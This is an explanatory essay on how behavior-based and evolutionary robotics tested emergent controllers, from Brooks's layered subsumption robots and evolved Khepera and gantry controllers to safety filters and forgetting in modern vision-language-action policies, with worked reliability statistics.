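# How Behavior-Based and Evolutionary Robotics Validated Emergent Controllers Before Deployment

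## What is an emergent controller, and why is it hard to check?

A robot's controller is the program or network that turns its sensor readings into motor commands. Ordinarily an engineer decides what the robot should do, writes a procedure for doing it, and can later point to the lines of code responsible. From the mid-1980s, two schools of robotics gave up the ability to trace behavior to particular lines. Behavior-based roboticists built a controller from many simple sense-and-act modules that ran in parallel, with no central model of the world, and the robot's overall behavior arose from their joint activity. Evolutionary roboticists produced controllers by repeated variation and selection, keeping the ones whose robots performed best. In both schools, a robot might explore a building or gather objects although nobody had written a procedure for doing so.

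Behavior of this sort is called emergent because it arises from the interaction of parts, body and surroundings, none of which contains a description of it. Philosophers have long argued over the term, but roboticists have mostly avoided that debate. Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard (2005), in *New Robotics*, concede that the term is controversial and use it to mean "not being preprogrammed". They also treat emergence as a matter of degree, with behavior being more emergent the further it is from the designer's decisions. A paint-spraying arm that replays a fixed series of movements is near the low end of that scale, while a robot whose designer chose only a scoring rule and left the rest to evolution is near the high end.

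### Sensing, acting and the body

Robots of the 1970s and early 1980s mostly worked in a cycle of sensing, building a model of the world, planning, and acting. One cycle could take one to five minutes, or longer. In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts how several groups independently began to rethink this approach around 1984 because the robots could not keep up with a changing world. The new designs used short connections from sensors to motors. A sensor reading produced a motor command, which moved the robot, and the movement changed the next reading.

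This loop can put a robot's actions in order without the programmer specifying that order. Suppose a robot should perform action A and then action B. A conventional program lists them in order. In the robots Brooks describes, A sometimes changes something in the world, the robot's sensors detect the change, and the new reading triggers B. An observer sees A followed by B, but the program contains no instruction to do B after A. If the world does not change as expected, the robot does not perform B.

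A robot's behavior also depends on its body, including its shape, the placement of its sensors and the materials of its limbs, as Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012) argue from a series of animals and machines in *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*. Their most extreme example is the passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a ramp with no motors, sensors or processor. The slope, the lengths of the leg segments, the distribution of mass and the shape of the feet produce the whole gait. The device has no program to inspect, and it walks only on inclines of certain angles.

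Puppy, a four-legged robot from the same Zurich laboratory, adds a very small controller. Motors at the hips and shoulders swing the legs back and forth in a regular rhythm, with no feedback from the ground. Springs in the legs, a flexible spine and gravity turn the swinging into a run in which all four feet leave the floor. Pfeifer and colleagues found that the gait stabilizes itself only if the feet have little friction with the ground. A floor with more grip could therefore disrupt the run, even though no part of the controller deals with the floor.

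### The Didabots

The standard small example of emergence is a set of simple wheeled robots that the engineer Marinus Maris and the ethologist René te Boekhorst built at Zurich University's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and described in 1996. The robots are called Didabots, short for "didactic robots". In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) call them "Swiss robots" because they tidy up.

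Each robot has a motor on either side and an infrared sensor at each front corner. Each sensor sends out a signal and measures how strongly it bounces back, which gives a rough distance to an object. The program has only two reflexes. If the sensor on one side detects something, the robot turns toward the other side, and if neither does, it drives straight on. When three or four of these robots run among randomly scattered Styrofoam cubes, they push most of the cubes into two or three heaps and leave a few against the walls.

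The heaps form because the sensors sit farther apart than the length of a cube. A cube directly ahead falls between them and triggers neither, so the robot keeps driving and pushes the cube along. When a second cube comes up on one side, the sensor on that side fires, the robot turns away, and the first cube stays behind next to the second. Over many repetitions, the cubes accumulate into heaps. This behavior depends on the blind spot straight ahead, which is a defect if the robot is considered as an obstacle avoider.

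Moving one sensor changes the robot's behavior, even with the same program and arena. If the front left sensor is shifted toward the middle of the robot, a cube ahead triggers it, so the robot turns away instead of pushing the cube, and no heaps form. Pfeifer and Bongard present this result in a drawing and its caption, without saying how many trials were run. A trial is one run from a set starting condition to success, failure or a time limit. Without those counts, the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for how reliably either arrangement behaves.

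They also list the physical conditions required for heaps to form. The cubes must be neither too large nor too small, and light enough to push. Walls must enclose the arena, or the robots drive off. The ground must be flat and have the right friction, so soap on the floor would prevent the result. The program specifies none of these conditions. Such a list is a first sketch of the behavioral envelope, the set of conditions under which a controller does its task at or above a stated success rate. But it leaves out the boundaries, such as the weight at which a cube becomes too heavy, which would have to be measured.

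Pfeifer and colleagues hold that systems designed for emergence tend to be more adaptive and robust. Yet they also say that the passive walker stops working if anything changes, such as the angle of the slope. They call this the trade-off of cheap design, their name for using physics to do what a controller would otherwise do. Their answer is to add redundancy, such as a second kind of sensor that works when the first does not. That may well restore robustness, but testers still have to find out which features of the surroundings the robot relies on.

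### How the two schools made controllers

Behavior-based control gives a robot a separate module for each behavior, such as avoiding obstacles or exploring, and each module has its own path from sensors to motors. An older design divided the controller into units for perception, modeling and planning. In a behavior-based controller, a scheme built into the network determines which module controls which part of the robot at any moment. In the best-known version, Brooks's subsumption architecture, higher layers can override signals from lower layers, which keep running. His first robot of this type, Allen, used sonar to keep clear of people and furniture while a higher layer chose somewhere to go. The exploring module needs no code for avoiding collisions because the designer relies on the avoidance module for that. Each module is short and easy to read, but the robot's overall behavior depends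 on how the modules combine in a particular body and a particular room.

Evolutionary robotics starts from an encoding, a way to write any candidate controller as a string of numbers. The usual controller is an artificial neural network, and the numbers are its weights. In the simplest kind, a single-layer network, each motor command is

command = f(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ + b),

where the s values are sensor readings, the w values are weights, b is a constant and f squeezes the sum into the motor's range. A robot with eight sensors and two wheels then needs eight weights and one constant per wheel, eighteen numbers in all. The computer fills a population of such strings, often at random, and runs each one on a simulated or physical robot. A formula converts the robot's performance into a score, the fitness. Selection discards the low scorers. Variation makes new strings from the survivors,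 by recombination (splicing parts of two strings) and mutation (small random changes), and the cycle repeats, commonly for many generations.

The designer specifies a score rather than a behavior, and the score can fail to guide evolution toward a good controller. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (Kuckling, 2023) describes two common problems. If every early candidate fails about equally badly, the scores give selection no basis for choosing among them. If a mediocre behavior is easy to reach and scores fairly well, evolution may settle on it. Designers fix both problems by building more of their own knowledge into the fitness formula, so the result still depends on their skill.

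### Validation, verification and the limits of reading code

A controller can pass verification and fail validation, or the reverse. Verification means showing, often by proof, that a controller or a model of it meets a written specification. Validation means gathering evidence that the controller does what people want in the conditions where it will be used.

In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks names "convergence" as one of the challenges for the field. It requires demonstrating or proving that a robot's program will make its external behavior achieve a given task. For wall following, he suggests specifying the task in terms of the robot's own sensors. If the robot's heading is taken as north, the readings from the sonars pointing north-east, east and south-east must stay within set ranges. A proof would have to consider every arrangement of the world that could have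 produced the current readings, every result of the action the controller computes from them, and every set of readings that might follow, and show that the new readings always fall in range.

That would be verification, which would not show whether the specification captures what anyone wanted. A robot that kept its three sonars in range beside a slowly moving trolley would satisfy the specification but might end up in the wrong part of the building. Validation includes noticing this and deciding whether it matters. Even the proof depends on measurements. Brooks cites a robot whose compass gave different directions for north in different parts of its domain, each consistent over time. The experimenter could not know what the compass would read at an exact spot without taking it, or a similar sensor, there.

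In code review, a person reads a program and compares each part with what it should do. Engineers rely on it for both of these, though it is neither. It assumes that each required behavior has a matching part of the program. *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter in Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier's textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999), warns against this assumption. An observer divides a robot's activity into "following the wall" or "going to the exit", but the robot need not have an internal module for each. A reviewer who looked for the heap-making routine in the Didabots would find two reflexes for turning away from things. The reviewer could approve every line and still not know whether a robot would make heaps, because the robots with the shifted sensor run the same program and make none.

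Emergent behavior can still be explained. Pfeifer and Bongard explain the heaps in a few sentences, using the sensor spacing and the size of the cubes. They claim that nobody can predict the behavior from the program alone, and the result of moving the sensor supports this. For a robot this simple, a careful engineer who knew the program, the body and the arena could probably have predicted the heaps.

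Evolved networks also lack readable rules. A reviewer can read all eighteen numbers in the example above and calculate the motor commands for any set of sensor readings, but there is no requirement to check a weight of, say, −0.73 against. According to the same textbook chapter, evolution often makes it hard for designers to understand why a robot does what it does. Review still catches ordinary faults, such as a sensor connected to the wrong input. Some automatic methods avoid weights altogether. One that Kuckling describes assembles controllers from twelve handwritten modules, which people can read. But someone has to write the modules, and their choice limits the tasks the method can handle. Readable modules also don't solve the Didabot problem.

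### Learned policies

Most recent research on robot control concerns learned policies, which are controllers that engineers train on demonstrations or rewards. Today these controllers are usually large neural networks. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs robot actions.

These controllers are usually trained by adjusting the weights of one network step by step, whereas the evolved networks of the 1990s were selected from many. Many VLAs have billions of weights, while a typical early evolved controller had a few dozen or a few hundred. VLAs also take written instructions, which the older robots never did, so a tester must vary the wording as well as the lighting and objects.

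Code review can't verify their behavior either, because an optimization process set the weights according to a score or a set of examples, and no line of the program states the behavior. Their behavior also depends on the robot's body and surroundings. A policy trained with a camera in one position may fail if the camera is moved a few centimeters, for much the same reason that the Didabots stopped making heaps.

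### What "deployment" meant

In most of this research, deployment meant moving a controller from simulation to a laboratory robot, not putting a robot to work for a customer. Evolution needs many trials, which are easier to run in simulation, so researchers commonly evolved controllers in simulation and copied the best one to a physical robot. If the controller still did its task there, it had transferred. Any difference between its performance in simulation and on the robot is called the reality gap.

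Kuckling tabulates 21 selected studies that used evolution or a related method to design controllers for groups of robots before the robots began their task. Only nine included physical robots, often about twenty small wheeled robots called e-pucks, doing things such as gathering in one place. He wrote that, as of 2023, robot swarms had no real-world application yet. Single robots have a somewhat better record, and a few controllers from both behavior-based and evolutionary robotics were used outside the laboratory. But in evolutionary robotics papers, "in reality" usually means in an arena that the experimenters built.

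Behavior-based robotics fits this description less well. According to Brooks, most of its work used physical robots from the start, so the builders had no controller to transfer from simulation. Some of these robots, such as Flakey at the research institute SRI International, ran in ordinary, unaltered offices. For Brooks and his colleagues, the risk came when they added a new module to a robot that already worked, and they tested at every such step.

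## How were subsumption robots tested layer by layer?

Brooks designed the subsumption architecture so that he could test a robot long before finishing it. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986) lists eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects (level 0) to reasoning about how objects behave and changing plans accordingly (level 7). Each level informally describes what the robot should do in any surroundings it meets. At the time, his robot Allen had level 0, level 1 (wandering without hitting things), and a partial version of level 2 (exploring).

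The builder begins with a complete controller for level 0 and debugs it thoroughly. "We never alter that system," Brooks writes. The builder then adds a second layer of modules, which can read signals inside level 0 and replace some of them, and repeats the process for each further level. The robot can run as soon as level 0 works, so testing on the floor starts early. In older designs, a robot could not run until some version of every unit existed, and changing one unit could force changes in its neighbors.

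### How one layer overrides another

Each module is a finite state machine, a small program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Brooks never needed more than sixteen states per module. Modules run at their own pace and send short messages along "wires". Each input keeps only the latest message and modules don't confirm receipt, so messages often get lost.

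A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. Suppression replaces a module's input with the higher layer's message for a set time, and inhibition blocks a module's output for a set time. When the higher layer stops sending messages, the time runs out and the lower layer's signals get through again. If a higher layer crashes or computes too slowly, the robot therefore falls back on its simpler behavior. But this gives no protection against a higher layer that sends wrong commands promptly.

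### Allen's three layers

Allen was a wheeled cylinder about 17 inches across, with a ring of twelve sonars. A separate machine, linked by radio, did most of its computing.

Level 0 has six modules. Sonar discards invalid readings and turns the rest into a map of the obstacles around the robot. Feelforce treats every obstacle point as if it repelled the robot, with a force that falls off as the square of the distance. Leaving out a constant, the total is

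F = −(u₁/d₁² + u₂/d₂² + … + uₙ/dₙ²),

where dᵢ is the distance to point i and uᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing toward it. An object one meter away counts four times as much as an object two meters away. If F is large enough, Runaway sends a command to Turn, which rotates the robot on the spot and hands over to Forward, which drives it. Collide has a separate job. Whenever the map shows something dead ahead, it sends Forward a halt message, whether or not the robot is moving.

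With only this layer running, Allen drove to a large empty space and stayed there until something came near. Two people could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives. It hit nothing over a number of hours, although Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. He expected that a fast enough object or a very cluttered room might cause a collision, but gives no figure for the speed or the clutter. The herding was probably a better test than running time alone, because a robot that settles in open space spends most of its time far from anything it could hit.

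Level 1 adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander picks a new heading about every ten seconds. Avoid combines that heading with the force from Feelforce and sends the result to Turn, where it suppresses the command from Runaway. Brooks's rule preserves the lower layer's code, but not necessarily its influence on the robot. While the robot wanders, Avoid steers it instead of Runaway, and only the halt message from Collide reaches the wheels exactly as before.

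On the floor, Allen now set off in a random direction after a few seconds. It tended to overshoot slightly and get close enough to obstacles to trigger Runaway. Brooks attributed this to uncalibrated sonars and repulsion functions. Avoid let the robot get closer to obstacles than Runaway did. Testing at level 0 could not have revealed this mismatch, since neither module was faulty by itself.

Level 2 gives the robot a destination. When Allen has been idle for a few seconds, a module called Whenlook inhibits wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. The Pathplan module converts the corridor into headings, which suppress those from Wander and pass through Avoid. Because Avoid may change a heading to get around an obstacle, another module adds up the robot's actual movements so that Pathplan can correct the course. Brooks meant to find corridors with a pair of cameras, but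 that software was unfinished, so he used sonar.

Brooks first tested level 2 in simulation, using a stand-in module that supplied exact data on two corridors. He added a random error of up to 5 percent to every turn and movement. The simulated robot avoided a square obstacle, approximately reached both goals and went back to wandering. When people walked in front of the physical robot, Allen, it made a detour and still reached its original goal, even where it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles.

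Brooks also describes a failure that occurred when a bad sonar reading put the goal behind a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly canceled, Avoid did not act on the small remaining motion, and the robot stopped. A few seconds later, Whenlook started a new search. The upper layer made up for a weakness in the lower layer without requiring changes to the lower layer.

### The three sources of bugs

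Brooks explains this order of work in his essay *Intelligence without representation*, written in 1987 and published in 1991. When a builder adds a second layer, a bug can come from the old layer, the new layer or the interaction between them. Long testing beforehand rules out the old layer, which makes the bug easier to find and leaves only the new layer to change.

Looking for a new fault in the newest layer is sound debugging advice, for the same reason that experimenters change one thing at a time. It is less convincing as a reason to trust the old layer, because tests show only that a layer works in the situations where it ran, and a new layer changes those situations. Level 0 alone took Allen to open floor and left it there. Level 1 sent it off again every ten seconds, and level 2 took it through narrow gaps. A fault in level 0 that appeared only in narrow gaps could go unnoticed through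 hours of testing until level 2 was added. A builder who followed the advice strictly would then look for the fault in level 2.

The rule also requires foresight. Allen's Turn module has an output line that signals when the robot is busy, but nothing uses it until level 2. Brooks either knew at level 0 that he would want this signal or added the line later. The extra line is harmless, but the builder of a larger robot would have to guess which signals many future layers will need.

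Adding layers also increases the number of possible interactions. Three layers form three pairs, eight layers form 28, and some bugs appear only when more than two layers interact. In the 1987 essay, Brooks reports that three layers had run on a physical robot and six in simulation, and that debugging every existing layer before adding another had been practical so far. He leaves open the question of how many layers builders could stack before the interactions became too complex.

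Genghis, a six-legged walking robot built soon afterward in the same laboratory, had layers that let it stand, walk without sensing, adapt its legs to rough ground, lift them over obstacles, correct for tilt, use whiskers, respond to people and follow them. Brooks reported that each ability was added without changing the network that had already been debugged. For example, adapting to rough ground is sometimes the wrong response, so readings from a tilt sensor inhibit it at those times. This keeps the tested code intact, but someone reading only the lower layer can no longer tell when it applies.

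### Testing in the real world

Brooks's other maxim was to test robots in the real world. In the 1986 article, he already declared that he would build no artificial environment for his robot, because he thought it a mistake to make a special world in which the robot's models are exact. The essay explains how such a world misleads a programmer. If a laboratory has matte walls, square corners and colored blocks as the only obstacles, a programmer can easily write a module that depends on one of those features without knowing it. Other modules come to depend on its output, and soon the whole controller relies on the special room. In an ordinary building, the programmer finds that every piece needs rebuilding, and perhaps the design as well. Brooks thought it much safer to simplify the robot than the world, and he distrusted simulated robots for similar reasons.

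The Didabots support the worry about hidden dependence, since their heaps form only with cubes of the right size. They also show that testing in an ordinary room doesn't remove this risk. Following Brooks's maxim eliminates artificial regularities, but every real place has regular features of its own, and a controller debugged in one machine room may come to depend on them.

Brooks also opposed testing on contrived hard cases. When he gave talks, people would bet him that some change to the surroundings would make his robot do the wrong thing. He called the taste for obscure cases "puzzlitis" and argued that handling them makes a controller more complex and so less robust overall. He thought problems that arise naturally should drive the design. This is reasonable if a failure does little harm, as with his robot Allen. If a failure could injure someone, rare cases matter too, and testers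 may wait a long time for them to arise naturally.

Brooks held that a person can see at a glance how a robot is interacting with the world, which helps in spotting bugs such as collisions but less in finding their causes. Without looking at the signals inside, someone watching Allen stop in front of a wall could not tell whether its goal was unreachable or a halt message had stopped it.

### How good was the evidence?

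In an earlier memo with the same title as the 1986 article, Brooks (1985) gave the same instruction never to alter level 0, but demonstrated the controller only on a detailed simulation. By the time of the article, the physical robot had spent "a few hours" wandering around a laboratory and a machine room.

Brooks does not divide those hours into trials or give a success rate. If they totaled four, and collisions happen at random at a steady rate, then four hours without a collision would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates higher than about one every 80 minutes. A robot that hit something every two hours on average could quite easily have produced the same record. The observations show that the mechanism works, and people walking around in the same rooms made the test more demanding than a run in an empty arena. But the observations can't support a claim about reliability, and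 Brooks doesn't make a numerical one.

### Herbert and the critics

Jonathan Connell programmed Herbert, a subsumption robot, to collect empty soda cans from people's offices. According to Connell's *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989), over 40 independent behaviors ran on a loosely connected network of 24 processors. Herbert found cans with a laser rangefinder, picked them up with an arm and brought them home using a compass and proximity sensors.

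Herbert's modules exchanged no messages. After the can-finder had lined the robot up, the arm's modules read from the wheel encoders that the wheels had stopped, and the arm started to move. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would retract as if the robot had found the can itself.

Herbert was highly opportunistic, which made it less reliable. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls it "very unreliable" and states that there is no record of it ever completing a can retrieval without a flaw. Parts that each work fairly well may still produce this result, because their failures compound. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds nine times in ten, the whole sequence succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Testing each layer until it seems sound will not reveal this unless testers also count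 how many complete runs succeed.

Gat, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was not a neutral judge, because he had helped develop the rival method that controlled the two robots he compares with Herbert. Those robots, Tooth and Rocky III, gathered small objects and ran "many dozens of trials without failing". He concedes that Herbert's task was much harder. The comparison is not a case against layering, since his robots also had layers. Their upper layers gave the lower ones inputs or advice, whereas the upper layers in Brooks's design replaced the lower layers' results.

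Gat also complains, more generally, that subsumption has no mechanism "to enforce (or even support)" its own method of development. The architecture's one operation is overriding the signal on a wire, and nothing stops a programmer from editing level 0 or attaching a wire deep inside it. Brooks could fairly answer that many good engineering practices depend on discipline, but discipline is easier to maintain in a small laboratory with a three-layer robot than among many programmers with a deadline.

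Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who tried the architecture and reported on it in 1991, criticized the method more directly. In a passage quoted by Gat, they say that builders cannot design the layers independently because upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones. They add that even a small change to a low-level behavior or to the vehicle therefore means redesigning the whole controller. If they are right, builders who leave level 0 unaltered to make testing easier have little choice, because even correcting a mistake in it would require that redesign.

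Other accounts support this. *Experiences with the subsumption architecture* describes a simulator for testing such controllers, and lists duplicated code and the complexity of large systems among the issues that came up. Brooks himself allowed for interference, at least in nature. In a history of the ideas in Brooks's essay, Jordanous (2020) quotes his rough picture of evolution, in which "maybe new accretions interfere with the lower levels". None of this refutes what Brooks observed on Allen, which had few layers, all understood by one person.

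Hartley and Pipitone also object that a low level should sometimes override a higher one, which matters a good deal for safety. In subsumption, higher levels normally override lower ones. Allen's halt message remained effective at every level only because Brooks never attached a suppressing wire to it.

### A fixed safety layer under a learned policy

Engineers who work with VLAs have recently begun putting a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter passes, adjusts or stops each movement the policy outputs. This arrangement resembles Allen's level 0, except that the policy cannot override the filter, whereas Allen's higher levels could override level 0.

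Most of these filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, for instance where the arm would touch an obstacle. At every moment the filter solves a small optimization problem:

choose u to minimize ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where u_policy is the command from the policy, u is the command that goes to the motors and α is a positive constant. Far from obstacles h is large, the condition is easy to meet and the policy's command passes unchanged. As h shrinks, so does the speed at which the arm may approach, and at the boundary it may not approach at all. If h is accurate and the motors can always meet the condition, an arm that starts in the safe region stays there, whatever the policy proposes.

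Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, compute such a function from the robot's perception of the scene as it works, and apply it to the whole arm and anything in its grip. They tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks among obstacles, with π0.5, a VLA they did not retrain. The collision avoidance rate rose from 23.1 to 91.2 percent, and the robot completed more tasks than without the filter. They also ran it on a physical Franka arm in cluttered scenes, with moving obstacles and people interfering.

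That is a large improvement, and far better documented than Allen's few hours. The robot still collides in roughly one run in eleven, because the mathematical condition protects it only from obstacles that h represents correctly. *VLSA* (2025) presents an earlier filter as a "plug-and-play" layer, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) addresses moving obstacles. All of these filters deal with harms that someone has already specified, so a collision filter would not stop a robot from putting the wrong medicine on the tray.

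Brooks's argument about bugs applies better to this arrangement than to his own robots, because the filter is separate code with a narrow job, engineers can test it with many policies, and a new policy can't suppress it. Engineers still have to test how the filter and policy interact. The filter can hold an arm back from an obstacle while the policy keeps pushing toward it, so the robot stands still, much as Allen did in front of the wall. The filter can also push the arm into positions that never occurred in the policy's training.

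### What an update can break

The policy has no counterpart to level 0 that stays unchanged through an update. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, usually adjusts weights throughout the network. Because the robot uses the same weights for old and new skills, training it to fold towels can make it worse at stacking cups. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

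*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when VLAs learn from one set of real-world demonstrations after another without any countermeasure. Replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training, largely prevented it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) mostly agrees, despite its title, because its encouraging results also involve replay. It adds that large pretrained models behave very differently from small ones, and that old skills sometimes improve after training on new tasks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) makes a similarly hopeful case for updates by reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from rewards for its own attempts.

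Forgetting can also affect abilities that no robot demonstration covered. A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model trained on web images and text, and *Actions as Language* (2025) describes how fine-tuning on narrow robot data erodes the general knowledge gained from that training. The robot may then fail when an instruction or scene differs from those in the robot data. The common fix is to mix web data into the training, but finding the right proportion takes many additional training runs and real-world evaluations.

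Some methods for teaching a robot's neural network new tasks freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, whose effect adds to the originals. This resembles Brooks's rule of leaving a working layer unchanged, but the similarity is mostly superficial. Brooks had tested level 0 of his robot Allen by itself, and he could identify the few wires that connected level 1 to it. The extra weights, however, can change the network's output for any input, including inputs from tasks the robot had already mastered.

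Old skills therefore still need retesting after an update even when average results are good, because the average can stay level while one skill gets much worse. Testing a policy with 50 skills in 20 trials each takes 1,000 trials after every update, whereas Brooks only had to check a new layer and its effects on the layers below.

A safety filter lowers the risk of those trials if it is truly separate from the policy. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that takes some of its information from the VLA itself. It uses a few of the network's attention heads, components that pick out the relevant parts of an image, which reliably locate the object the policy is about to approach. The filter treats that object as the target and everything else in the scene as an obstacle. This method is fast enough to run at every step, whereas earlier filters that queried a second large model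 could do so only at the start of a task. But if the policy heads for the wrong object, the filter stops protecting that object. Fine-tuning may also change what those heads respond to, so engineers who use this design have to retest the filter whenever they update the policy, even if the filter's code hasn't changed.

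## What can trials on a physical robot establish?

Brooks's robots ran for hours without anyone counting trials. In evolutionary robotics, every candidate controller must be tested and scored, because selection depends on the scores. In the early 1990s, at least two groups obtained all of these scores on physical robots. Their controllers therefore faced no reality gap between simulation and hardware, and each already had a record of physical tests when evolution ended.

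### Evolution on the robot itself

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved a controller for Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 55 mm across with eight infrared proximity sensors. The robot drove around a looped corridor with polystyrene walls, and a cable connected it to the workstation that ran the evolution. The controller was a single-layer network whose two motor outputs also fed back into each other. Its fitness was

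Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i),

where V is the average speed of the wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, all scaled from 0 to 1. Because the three factors multiply, a robot had to be fast, straight and clear of the walls at once. Standing still scored zero, and spinning on the spot scored little more.

Each controller drove for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds. The computer then ran the wheels at random speeds for five seconds so that the next controller did not start where the last one had stopped. A generation of 80 controllers took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations took about 65 hours. By the fiftieth generation, the best controllers completed laps of the corridor without touching the walls.

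The hardware kept the best controllers well below the robot's top speed, even though the fitness formula rewarded speed. Khepera could reach 80 mm per second, but these controllers never went faster than 48. The network read its sensors only once every 300 milliseconds, so at top speed the robot would have covered 24 mm between readings, in a corridor only 8 to 12 cm wide. A simulation that updated the sensors continuously would not have reproduced this limit, and a controller evolved in it would probably have hit the walls of the real corridor.

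Floreano and Mondada also tested some of the best controllers in other rooms, in full sunlight, with unfamiliar objects in the way, and on other Khepera robots, whose sensors responded slightly differently. They report that the robot avoided every object in all these cases, but they don't say how many trials they ran.

### The gantry robot and the light in the room

Light caused much more trouble for a group at the University of Sussex, whose robot used vision. In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) hung a camera and a rotating mirror from an overhead frame, or gantry. Motors moved the assembly around a small arena as if it had two wheels. The controller received only the average brightness of up to three circular patches of the camera image, and the size and position of the patches evolved together with the network.

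The population had 30 controllers, and each generation took about an hour and a half. The group made the task harder in stages. The robot first had to approach a wall covered in white paper, then a narrow strip of paper, and finally a white triangle with a white rectangle nearby. About 15 generations into the last stage, some controllers approached the triangle and not the rectangle from all four starting positions. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, says the experiment took about 36 hours.

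These controllers were about 80 percent reliable, and only under certain lighting, according to a personal communication from Husbands that Jakobi cites. They failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds during the day or switched on the wrong overhead lights. When the group later hung up lamps that flashed at different frequencies, the controllers failed completely.

Harvey and colleagues had already noticed a similar problem. Controllers that evolved by day did poorly at night under artificial light, and vice versa. Evaluating one controller took perhaps three minutes, during which the daylight hardly changed, so selection could not favor controllers that coped with a change. The group therefore screened the gantry from daylight, which made evolution easier but narrowed the conditions that the trials covered.

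Some controllers evolved for the narrow strip depended on other bright features of the arena, and they chased reflections on the walls when started from a new position. Another controller depended on a programming mistake that had switched off the touch sensors, leaving one of the network's touch inputs to produce only random noise. The controller had evolved to use this noise to turn the robot while it searched for its target. Correcting the mistake could well have broken the controller, even though it had passed every trial.

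Testing on real hardware therefore removes the false regularities that a simulator introduces, but not the accidental regularities of a particular room or of the equipment around the robot. The same group did evolve one controller that generalized surprisingly well. It found smaller targets of different shapes from random starting positions and followed a moving white cylinder. This ability was not apparent from its fitness scores, and the group discovered it through further tests.

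Fitness scores also overstate how good the winner is. In the early stages of the gantry experiment, a controller's fitness was its worst score in four trials. This is a fairly strict rule, but if 30 controllers each succeed in only half of their trials, the chance that at least one succeeds in all four is about 86 percent. That controller would then rank as the best of the population. To learn its true success rate, a tester has to run it in new trials after selecting it.

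### Time, wear and the case for many robots

Mataric and Cliff (1996), in *Challenges in Evolving Controllers for Physical Robots*, doubted that evolution on hardware could be extended to harder tasks. They imagined a problem with five parameters, each tested at four values, in trials of 15 seconds. Testing one controller on every combination would take 1,024 trials, or a little over four hours. A population of 100 controllers would need about five years to complete 100 generations. They also argued that recharging batteries slows the work, and that a robot "cannot survive the necessary continuous testing".

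They called the five-year example exaggerated, but it shows how testing every controller under many conditions multiplies the time required. Floreano and Mondada finished in under three days because they gave each controller a single 24-second trial. Repeating all 8,000 of their evaluations under 1,024 conditions would have been infeasible, but testing only the final controller that thoroughly would have taken an afternoon.

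The best-known reply is to use more robots. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) calculate in *Embodied Evolution* that 100 robots working in parallel would cut the five years to 18 days, and each robot would take a hundredth of the wear. They built eight small robots that drew power from metal strips in the floor and put them in a pen with a lamp in the middle.

The evolution ran on the robots themselves, without a central computer. Each robot carried four network weights and an energy score that rose whenever it reached the lamp. From time to time it broadcast one of its weights, sometimes slightly changed, to any robot within a few centimeters. Robots with high energy broadcast more often and were less likely to replace their own weights with ones they received, so good weights tended to spread.

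In runs of 140 minutes, the evolved robots eventually reached the lamp more often than robots with the best weights the team had found by hand. The team's statistical test, on six runs of each kind, gave a probability of 0.935 that evolution was better, which is suggestive but just short of the usual 95 percent standard. The result also describes the population rather than any single controller. A robot kept its energy score when it accepted a new weight, so the score reflected every controller it had recently carried. To validate one controller, the team would have had to stop the evolution, fix the weights and count how often the robot reached the lamp.

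Running robots in parallel saves time but creates other problems. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the robots got in each other's way, and that a powered floor limits such trials to a laboratory or factory. Research robots also break down often. With eight robots, the experiment can continue when one breaks down, but someone still has to repair it.

### How much does a run of successes prove?

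Suppose evolution is over, and a tester runs the final controller 60 times without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − q)⁶⁰. The upper limit on q, at 95 percent confidence, is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − q)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

A robot that succeeds in all 60 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 4.9 percent, or about one run in 20. The tester can quickly estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of trials.

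When some trials fail, the calculation gives a range for the success rate. Jakobi later took a controller evolved in simulation and tested it on the Sussex gantry, where it succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. The 95 percent interval for its success rate runs from about 94 to 99 percent. The earlier gantry controllers have a reported success rate of 80 percent, without a number of trials. If that meant 16 successes in 20, the interval would run from 56 to 94 percent, which is too wide to distinguish a controller that barely works from a fairly good one.

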